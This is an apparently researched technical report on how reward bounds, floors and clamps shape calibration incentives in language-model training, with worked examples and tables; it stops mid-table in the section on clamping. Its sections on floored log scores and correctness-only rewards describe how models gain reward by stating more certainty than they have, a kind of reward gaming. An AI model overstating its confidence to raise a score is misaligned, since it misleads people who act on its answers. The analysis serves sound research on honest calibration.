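# How Reward Bounds and Clipping Change Calibration Incentives When Training Models

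## Confidence, calibration and scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The penalty, called log loss, grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the actual next token falls toward zero. A later stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program, a person or another model scores whole responses. These scores, called rewards, nearly always have a minimum and a maximum.

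A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on the answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor choosing a treatment, for whom a diagnosis given with "60% confidence" is more useful than a possibly wrong one stated without qualification. Whether a limit on the reward encourages overconfidence depends on how the designer imposes the limit and what else the model is rewarded for.

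### Three ways a model expresses confidence

The most direct source of a confidence score is the token probabilities. If a model writes "Paris", the probability it gave that token measures its confidence, and the model doesn't have to state it. Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens, and the result depends heavily on the rule. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, while Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, average over the tokens of the final answer. For an answer of ten tokens at 0.95 each, multiplying gives 0.60 and averaging gives 0.95. The result also depends on wording, because a model that is certain of the country may still split its probability between "US" and "United States". *I-CALM* (2026) gives both problems among its reasons for using a stated number instead.

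Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out, for instance as a percentage or on a scale from 0 to 10. Phrases such as "I am fairly sure" also express confidence, but less precisely. The model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its text, and the number need not equal the probability of the answer's own tokens.

The third way is to answer or abstain. This conveys much less information, because it indicates only whether confidence is above or below some threshold. How often a model abstains also depends heavily on whether the prompt makes abstaining look like an option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 checkpoints (versions saved at successive training stages) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt set out a scoring rule under which answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being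 right exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

Moon also compared abstention with stated confidence, this time without the extra line. A model that followed the rule and acted on its stated confidence would answer every question where that confidence was above the threshold and none where it was below, a difference of 100 percentage points in answer rate. The measured difference was about 6 points. For models of this size, an abstention rate is therefore weak evidence about any kind of confidence.

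### Calibration error and discrimination

Two numbers summarize how good a set of confidences is. Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bins. For each group it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

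AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
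|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

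Model A always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. All ten answers fall into one group, with confidence 60% and accuracy 60%, so its ECE is exactly 0, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B has the same ECE, and its confidence is more useful. Four of its five answers at 80% are right, as are two of its five at 40%. Among the 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, Model B's AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Model C ranks the answers in the same order as Model B and so has the same AUROC, but it is overconfident by 15 points in the higher-confidence group and 45 points in the lower one.

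Model A is like a weather forecast that just repeats the historical record for the date. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such a forecast as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Model A's calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. If it moves to harder questions and gets 30% of them right but still reports 60% confidence, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

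ECE can also improve without any change in how a model expresses doubt, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, it can fall when accuracy rises. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time. Results in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) show why ECE and AUROC need to be read together. On an unfamiliar set of questions, a model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.29, against 0.28 for the untrained version, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.64 against 0.54.

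Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness alone and tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. The model was right 63% of the time, so it would have gotten the same figures by always stating 100% confidence. The average probability of its answer tokens had nearly the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. The token probabilities were therefore about as inflated as the stated confidence, but they still carried information about which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues plausibly suggest that the token probabilities are inflated because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and is mostly copying by the time it writes the final answer.

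Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared all three expressions on the same questions. Models answered and reported their confidence, then chose in a separate step whether to pass the answer on to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that do not reason at length before answering, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted the later choice to abstain better than it predicted correctness, and Kumaran interprets it as a signal of readiness to stand by an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated and token-based confidence each helped to predict abstention after accounting for the other, which suggests that abstention does not depend on stated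 confidence alone.

These habits appear in models that were not trained to report their confidence honestly, and training can change them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions with a log score as the reward, and the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Before training, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78.

### Proper scores

A score is a reward computed from a reported probability and the actual outcome. In this report, higher scores are better, although much of the literature flips the sign and uses losses instead. Let q be the reported probability that an answer is right and p the true probability. An answer that has already been written is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that uncertainty remains because the predictor has limited information and computation. So p is the chance that the answer is right given the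 information and computation available to the model.

The expected score of a report q is

p × (score if right) + (1 − p) × (score if wrong).

Gneiting and Raftery call a score proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. They call it strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The log score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is

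p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The expected score therefore rises until q reaches p and then falls, so p is the unique best report.

The Brier score is minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Its expected value is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

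−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper as well.

It may seem that any score that falls as the report moves away from the outcome would do. The linear score, minus the plain gap |q − outcome|, shows otherwise. Its expected value is −p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which is a straight line in q with slope 2p − 1. A straight line has its highest point at an end. Whenever p is above 0.5 the best report is 1, and whenever p is below 0.5 the best report is 0. With a true probability of 0.7, the expected scores are:

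| Report | Log score | Brier score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 | −0.500 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.210 | −0.420 |
| 0.99 | −1.389 | −0.294 | −0.304 |
| 1 | −∞ | −0.300 | −0.300 |

The honest report has the best expected score under the log and Brier scores, but not under the linear score. At a report of 0.99, the expected log score is 0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01 = −0.007 − 1.382, so almost all of the expected penalty comes from the 30% of cases in which the answer is wrong. Raising the report from 0.99 to 1 lowers the expected Brier score by 0.006 and sends the expected log score to negative infinity. The Brier and linear scores both range from −1 to 0, but only the Brier score is proper, so being bounded does not determine whether a score is proper.

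A proper score also responds to both calibration, which ECE measures, and discrimination, which AUROC measures. Over the ten answers above, Model B, whose confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, has the best average Brier score, at −0.20. Model A, which states its average accuracy every time, averages −0.24, and the overconfident Model C averages −0.31.

Ma and colleagues use the linear form, rewarding stated confidence with minus its absolute gap from a target. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, object that a reward of this kind is not proper. Ma and colleagues' target combines whether this particular response was right with the share of right answers among several responses to the same question, which reduces the pull to extremes but doesn't remove it. With equal weights, a large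 group of responses and a true probability of 0.7, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell whether its response is right, its best report is 0.85.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeatedly samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, a response counts as better if it scores above the average of its group. Ma and colleagues used groups of eight. If reports of 99% confidence score higher on average than reports of 70% on the same kind of question, training makes reports of 99% more common, even if the model never calculates expected rewards.

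A correctness-only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It is the usual choice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between responses. A rubric reward is the number of points that a grader, usually another model, awards against a fixed list of criteria.

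Correctness-only rewards affect stated confidence and token probabilities differently. A stated number does not change the reward, so every report gets the same reward. This makes the reward proper in the weak sense, since no report does better than the honest one, but it gives the model no reason to be honest. For token probabilities, the reward behaves like the linear score. Suppose a question has two candidate answers whose chances of being right are 0.7 and 0.3. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while one that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. *SanSi* (2026) concludes more generally that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

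### Four meanings of bounding and clipping

Papers on this subject use "bounded" and "clipped" for at least four different things, with different effects on honest reporting.

Some scores are bounded by their formula. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a score bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. Their standard example is the Brier score plus 1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is strictly proper. Adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which report is best, so a designer can fit a bounded proper score into any range and keep it proper.

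A floored score has a minimum set by the designer. If the log score is floored at −3, every wrong answer with confidence above about 95% scores −3, while the score for a right answer still rises with confidence.

Clamping instead limits the reported probability to a range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, before scoring it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe using limits of 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The worst possible log score is then ln 0.001, or about −6.9, so the reward has a lower limit here too. But with a clamp, the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong stop changing at the same point. Honest reports remain best inside the range, and all reports beyond the same end earn the same score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model reports whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the clamp affects only 0 and 10. A report of 10 has a higher expected score than a report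 of 9 only when the chance of being right exceeds about 98%.

Ratio clipping is part of the training algorithm and does not change the reward. Both GRPO and the older PPO (proximal policy optimization) divide a token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated the response, and they limit how much that ratio can influence a single update.

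## Why pretraining with log loss tends to produce calibrated models

Pretraining uses the log score with no floor or clamp, so the penalty for confident errors is unlimited. Base models, which have been through pretraining only, are usually well calibrated on text like their training data. This calibration comes mostly from the log score being proper and from pretraining continuing until no easy improvements remain, and less from the unlimited penalty.

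### Log loss at every token

Let p now be the true distribution of the next token given the text so far, and q the model's distribution. Suppose the training text continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. The log score is strictly proper here too, so the expected loss is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of exactly 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1. With any number of possible tokens, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by Σ p ln(p/q), the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when q equals p.

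If the model gives probability zero to a token that occurs once in a trillion, its average loss over the whole corpus is infinite, however good its other predictions are. Real models avoid an infinite loss because the function that turns their raw outputs (logits) into probabilities never produces an exact zero. But a probability can still get close to zero, and the loss on that token keeps growing as it does.

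The log score also extends from tokens to documents. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole document. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that, apart from constants, the log score is the only proper score that can be computed from just the probability of what actually occurred. Any other proper score also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. Log loss became the standard mainly because it is practical, and its harshness was a side effect of that choice.

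Properness guarantees calibration only for a model that reaches the lowest possible loss, and no real model does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which log loss leads to poor calibration. Half of the data belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. Always answering 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss. An explanation of why language models are calibrated therefore has to consider what the models can represent as well as the loss they are trained on.

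### The rescaling argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a short argument of this kind. Treat the base model as a distribution q over a finite set of plausible strings, and the training data as a distribution p over the same set. Choose a threshold and let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above it. The calibration gap at that threshold is

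δ = |q(A) − p(A)|,

the difference between how often the model generates a string from A and how often the training distribution does.

Now multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is again 1. As a function of s, the expected log loss is

L(s) = constant − p(A) ln s + ln(s × q(A) + 1 − q(A)).

Its derivative at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. For example, if the model puts 60% of its probability on A but only 50% of the training text falls there, setting s = 2/3 brings the model's share down to 50% and lowers the loss by 0.02. If the model is flexible enough to approximate such a rescaling, training isn't finished until the model has learned it, so ordinary training should leave δ small.

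This is a weak form of calibration, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It covers a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence. Even a model that gives every string the same probability has δ = 0 at that threshold. A model can also be much too confident about some strings in A and underconfident about others, as long as the errors cancel. And the argument concerns the probabilities of particular strings, while a user wants to know whether an answer is right, however the model phrases it.

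Błasiok and colleagues address the first two gaps for predictors that output the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They prove that under any strictly proper score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would improve its expected score. If a predictor's 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% improves the expected score. If every forecast already matches its frequency, no replacement can improve it. A calibrated predictor may still be far from the best possible one, because calibration only rules out errors that could be corrected from the predictor's output alone.

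Applying this to large networks requires assuming that training has already made any improvement available from a smooth remapping, which a few additional layers could compute. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is true of well-trained networks, which is plausible but has not been proven for how networks actually train. The assumption also has to hold for the loss on new data. It is safer for a language model that sees most of its training text about once than for a network that goes over a small dataset many times, because the language model has nearly the same loss on new text as on training text.

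### From tokens to meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so a model with calibrated next-token probabilities is also calibrated about its answers. GPT-4's base version was well calibrated on such questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Calibration is harder on open-ended questions because the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study when a model trained only on tokens is also calibrated about meanings.

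To measure a model's semantic confidence, researchers ask it the same question many times and use a separate procedure to group the answers by meaning. The largest group gives the model's prediction, and that group's share of the samples is the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the prediction is Paris with 70% confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence.

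Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the rescaling argument. Suppose that when semantic confidence is 70%, accuracy is only 60%. The model could lower its log loss by reducing the probability of every string in the largest group whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They then assume, like Błasiok and colleagues, that pretraining has already made the adjustments that are easy to learn.

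What remains is to determine when the adjustment is easy, given that a language model can only make it one token at a time. Let g be the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group, given the tokens so far and the candidate next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the model has to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

1 + (e^τ − 1) × g

and then normalize, where τ depends on the model's confidence before it began to write. To go from 70% to 60%, e^τ must be about 0.64. A first token that makes "Paris" certain gets multiplied by 0.64, one that rules it out by 1, and one that leaves an even chance by 0.82.

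A model can do this only if a simple computation inside it yields g and the initial confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this as the model having to "know" its own distribution over answers. It must be able to predict, from the question alone, how often it would say Paris, even if it can't identify the right answer.

The condition leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated, whatever the phrasing. Reinforcement learning and similar post-training can break calibration because they replace log loss with another objective, so the argument no longer applies. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps first, can also break it, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in the last two cases, but doesn't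 rule it out.

Only one step has been fully proved, namely that a model is calibrated exactly when no helpful adjustment to its predictions exists. The other steps have been proved only in weaker forms, so the evidence for the whole explanation is largely experimental.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples showing whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. The models answered every question 50 times. The researchers measured calibration error with a smoothed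 version of ECE.

Nearly all of the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, in both styles and on all four datasets. Small models did about as well as large ones, even though they got far fewer questions right. The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the contrast with the other conditions:

| Calibration error | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
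| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The reward alone probably doesn't explain errors as large as these, around 0.95. An overconfident model's error can't be much larger than the share of questions it gets wrong, so these models must have been wrong about 95% of the time while giving nearly the same answer in every sample. Post-trained Qwen3 models normally reason before they answer, so being prompted to answer a competition problem immediately is unusual for them. When they could reason, they were better calibrated than their base versions.

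Comparing versions of one model is more informative about the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The supervised version, which was trained with log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This matches the theory, but it is only one model family, and DPO is related to reinforcement learning from human feedback but is not itself reinforcement learning with a bounded reward. In stating their general finding, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" in the November 2025 abstract, but refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the 2026 conference version.

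Chain of thought made base models underconfident on GSM8K. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. For example, a model whose correct answer appears in 60% of samples on every question has an accuracy of 100% but a confidence of only 60%. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

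Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the "knowing" condition directly. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small set of additional weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. This training requires only samples from the model, not correct answers. Calibration error was low where the predictions were accurate. Prediction and calibration were both poor mainly with chain of thought, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. A correlation across 15 data points doesn't prove the mechanism, but the results could easily have contradicted it.

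### Whether the unlimited penalty matters

The remapping argument does not require an unlimited penalty. If 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, changing them to 60% improves the average log score, which is unbounded, by 0.023 and the average Brier score, which is bounded, by 0.010. Błasiok and colleagues prove their main result first for the squared loss, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. They show that smooth remapping can reduce this loss by at least the square of their measure of calibration error. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their equivalence to proper losses in general.

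The same holds for next-token prediction. There are too many possible sequences to sum over, so Shao and colleagues score each token separately, which only requires a sum over the vocabulary. For a token i that occurs, their version of the Brier score is 2qᵢ − Σ qⱼ², which always lies between −1 and 1. Its expected value is Σ pⱼ² − Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ)², which is again highest when q = p. A model that matches every next-token distribution also matches the distribution of whole documents.

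Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models with the Brier score and another bounded proper score, and used both to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report better generation than with log loss. This shows that bounded proper scores can train useful language models, but they evaluated text quality, not calibration, and the LLaMA models had already been pretrained with log loss. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) also applies a squared score, to models that generate text through continuous vectors. Pretraining a large model from the start on a bounded proper score and then testing its calibration would give much better evidence about calibration.

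An unlimited penalty doesn't guarantee calibration. The logistic regression above used log loss, and so did an earlier generation of image classifiers, which were poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training on small datasets until the networks fitted them perfectly, which made the loss on the training images a poor guide to the loss on new ones. DPO's loss is also a logarithm with no upper limit, but it measures how well a model predicts which of two responses people preferred, and a model can do that well without assigning calibrated probabilities to its answers.

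Because log loss has no upper limit, it penalizes extreme errors more heavily than a bounded loss does, and training corrects them more strongly. If an outcome occurs after the model gave it a probability of 0.01, raising the corresponding logit reduces the log loss at a rate of 0.99 but the squared loss at a rate of only 0.02. The squared loss is almost flat when that probability is near zero, so it does little to correct a confidently wrong model, even though the true probabilities would give the best expected score.

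Shao and colleagues ran into a related problem with label smoothing, a common precaution against overconfidence that trains a model to keep a small probability on every token. Models trained with the bounded scores tended to lose this small probability, because losing it barely lowered the expected score. In an example with 100 labels, where one label had a target probability of 0.901, putting all of the probability on that label reduced the expected Brier score only from 0.812 to 0.802. Under the log score, the reduction would have been infinite. To fix this, they added a logarithmic penalty that applied only to tokens whose probability had fallen too low.

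### Errors that a calibrated base model still makes

These arguments all concern calibration on the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to carry over to a set of questions only if the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. They say it may not carry over to TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the Australian example, a model that gives "Sydney" 10% is perfectly calibrated about how the text continues, although Sydney is never the capital. If most writers on a topic repeat a mistake, a model with good next-token calibration will give that mistake a high probability.

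The tests also don't measure the confidence a model states. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the confidence a writer would express, which may not match the model's own accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews the related suggestion that models state too much confidence because they imitate how people express uncertainty.

Even with error-free training text, a calibrated base model makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. Consider a test in which half of the items are valid strings from the training distribution and the other half are random errors, and let the model accept every string to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If m is its misclassification rate on this test, then

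error rate when generating ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap at the threshold 1/|E|.

The two halves have equal weight, so 2m is the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most their total probability under the model. The share of valid text rejected exceeds the model's total probability below the threshold by at most δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has no more than 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. The probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors add up to the model's error rate, so 2m is at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

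Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern helps with a person whose birthday was not in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

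singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million examples, this comes to about 18% minus δ. With only a million examples it is about 8% minus δ, so the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the singleton rate needs a lot of data.

Better calibration would not remove these errors. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the work, constructs a model with no calibration gap at any threshold. The model reproduces the answers it has seen. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate. When it guesses a birthday, it gives that date a probability of at most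 1/365, so it isn't overconfident. But a user who sees only the sampled date can't tell how low that probability was.

A model can avoid such errors by departing from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its δ is large because "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in the training text, yet it never gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

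## When a score is cut off at a floor

When the log score is the reward in reinforcement learning, a model that states 100% confidence and is wrong receives negative infinity, which no training algorithm can use. Designers therefore limit the score, usually by setting a floor on it or by clamping the reported probability. The two methods can look almost the same in code, but a floor rewards a model for claiming more certainty than it has, while a clamp does not if the question is yes-or-no.

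### Why a floor rewards false certainty

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search the news and forecast events. They used the Brier score for their main results but also tried a log score that treated the probability of the actual outcome as at least 0.001. A counterexample in their appendix shows that this floored score is not proper.

Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, and the less likely one has a probability δ below 0.001. An honest forecaster reports δ for it, and a dishonest one reports zero. If the unlikely outcome occurs, both receive the floor score of ln 0.001, or about −6.9. If the likely outcome occurs, the dishonest forecaster receives 0 and the honest one receives ln(1 − δ), which is slightly negative. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is therefore higher by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ), which is about 0.0005 when δ = 0.0005.

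This example covers only outcomes less likely than the floor, but the incentive also applies to some outcomes that are more likely. Let ε be the floor expressed as a probability, p the true chance that an answer is right, and d = 1 − p the chance that it is wrong. The score for a report q is ln max(q, ε) if the answer is right and ln max(1 − q, ε) if it is wrong.

The floor has no effect on reports between ε and 1 − ε, where the expected score peaks at the honest report, p. Above 1 − ε, the penalty for being wrong stops growing, but the reward for being right keeps rising until the report reaches 1. Below ε, the expected score likewise rises as the report falls to 0. The best report must therefore be p, 1 or 0.

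For an answer that is more likely right than wrong, this leaves a choice between p and 1. Honesty earns p ln p + d ln d, provided d is at least ε, and certainty earns d ln ε. Certainty earns more when

d × ln(d/ε) < −p ln p.

The left side is how much honest reporting raises the average score through wrong answers, and the right side is how much it lowers the average score through right answers. If d is small, the right side is close to d, and the condition becomes ln(d/ε) < 1. A model therefore scores higher by claiming certainty whenever its chance of error is below about eε ≈ 2.7ε.

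The approximation is less accurate for higher floors, but the exact condition is easy to solve numerically:

| Lowest possible score | Floor as a probability | Claiming certainty pays when the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.27% |
| −4.6 | 0.01 | 2.7% |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 12.7% |
| −2.3 | 0.10 | 24% |
| −1.4 | 0.25 | 50% |

With a floor at −3, a model that is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.325 if it reports 90% and −0.300 if it reports 100%. If the floor is raised to about −1.4, reporting its true confidence is never strictly the best choice.

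A designer who wants rewards between −1 and 0 might cut the log score off at −1. Reporting 100% then scores 0 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, reporting 100% earns −0.40 on average, while reporting 60% earns −0.67. At exactly 50%, reporting either 0% or 100% earns −0.50 on average, while reporting 50% earns −0.69. The best policy is to report 100% for every answer that is more likely right than wrong and 0% for every answer that is more likely wrong. The Brier score has the same range, but honest reporting is optimal under it for every belief.

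*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the log score can be interpreted as a bettor's logarithmic utility. The bettor divides a sum of money between two outcomes and keeps only what was on the one that occurs. Putting everything on one outcome risks ruin, so it makes sense to leave a little on the other. A floor on the score guarantees that the bettor keeps at least a fraction ε of the money. If ε is 0.1%, leaving 0.2% on an unlikely outcome adds little protection, and the bettor does better by moving it to the favorite.

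### Small floors in practice

Examiners encountered this problem decades before large language models. In some multiple-choice tests, students assign a probability to each option, and the examiner applies a log score to the probability they gave the right one. *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests* (Rippey, 1986) describes a program that used such a score with a cutoff at 0.01. Rippey reported that this score rewards honesty only for probabilities between 0.027 and 0.973, which agrees with the table above.

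Rippey called the deviation negligible, and for that program it was, because students could only assign probabilities in steps of 0.1. These steps were so coarse that the floor had little effect on which one a student should choose. With two options and a floor at 0.01, a student choosing between 90% and 100% should choose 100% if the chance of error is below 4.4%, compared with 5% under ordinary rounding.

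Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) overlooked the effect in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, where they wrongly wrote that students maximize their expected score under a truncated log score only by giving honest estimates. The error probably didn't matter for their main experiment. They gave participants facts that ruled out one, two, three or four of five options, so a participant who used the facts properly would give each remaining option 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%. Only 100% is extreme enough for a floor of 0.01 to matter, and in that case 100% was the honest estimate.

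A small floor can matter more when there are many possible outcomes. Setting one outcome to zero and scaling up the rest is worthwhile under the same condition as before, with d now standing for that outcome's probability. But a forecaster can do this to many outcomes at once. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 90%, and a hundred alternatives have 0.1% each. With a floor of 0.001, giving 100% to the leading answer doesn't lower the score when an alternative is right, because all the alternatives were already at the floor. It raises the score by 0.105 when the leading answer is right, or by 0.095 on average. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting no chance of error when the true chance is 10%, even though the floor is only 0.1%. A floored log score would have a similar effect on next-token prediction, where thousands of tokens may each have a tiny probability.

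### Clamping the report

A clamp leaves the log score unchanged for reports between ε and 1 − ε, so honest reporting is still optimal there. If p is outside that range, the clamp moves an honest report to the nearest end, which is the best available value, so honesty is optimal in that case too. The clamp's only effect is to give the same score to all reports beyond the same end, such as 99.95% and 100% when ε = 0.001.

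The difference from a floor is easiest to see for an answer with a 0.2% chance of error:

| Report | Expected score with a floor at 0.001 | Expected score with a clamp at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
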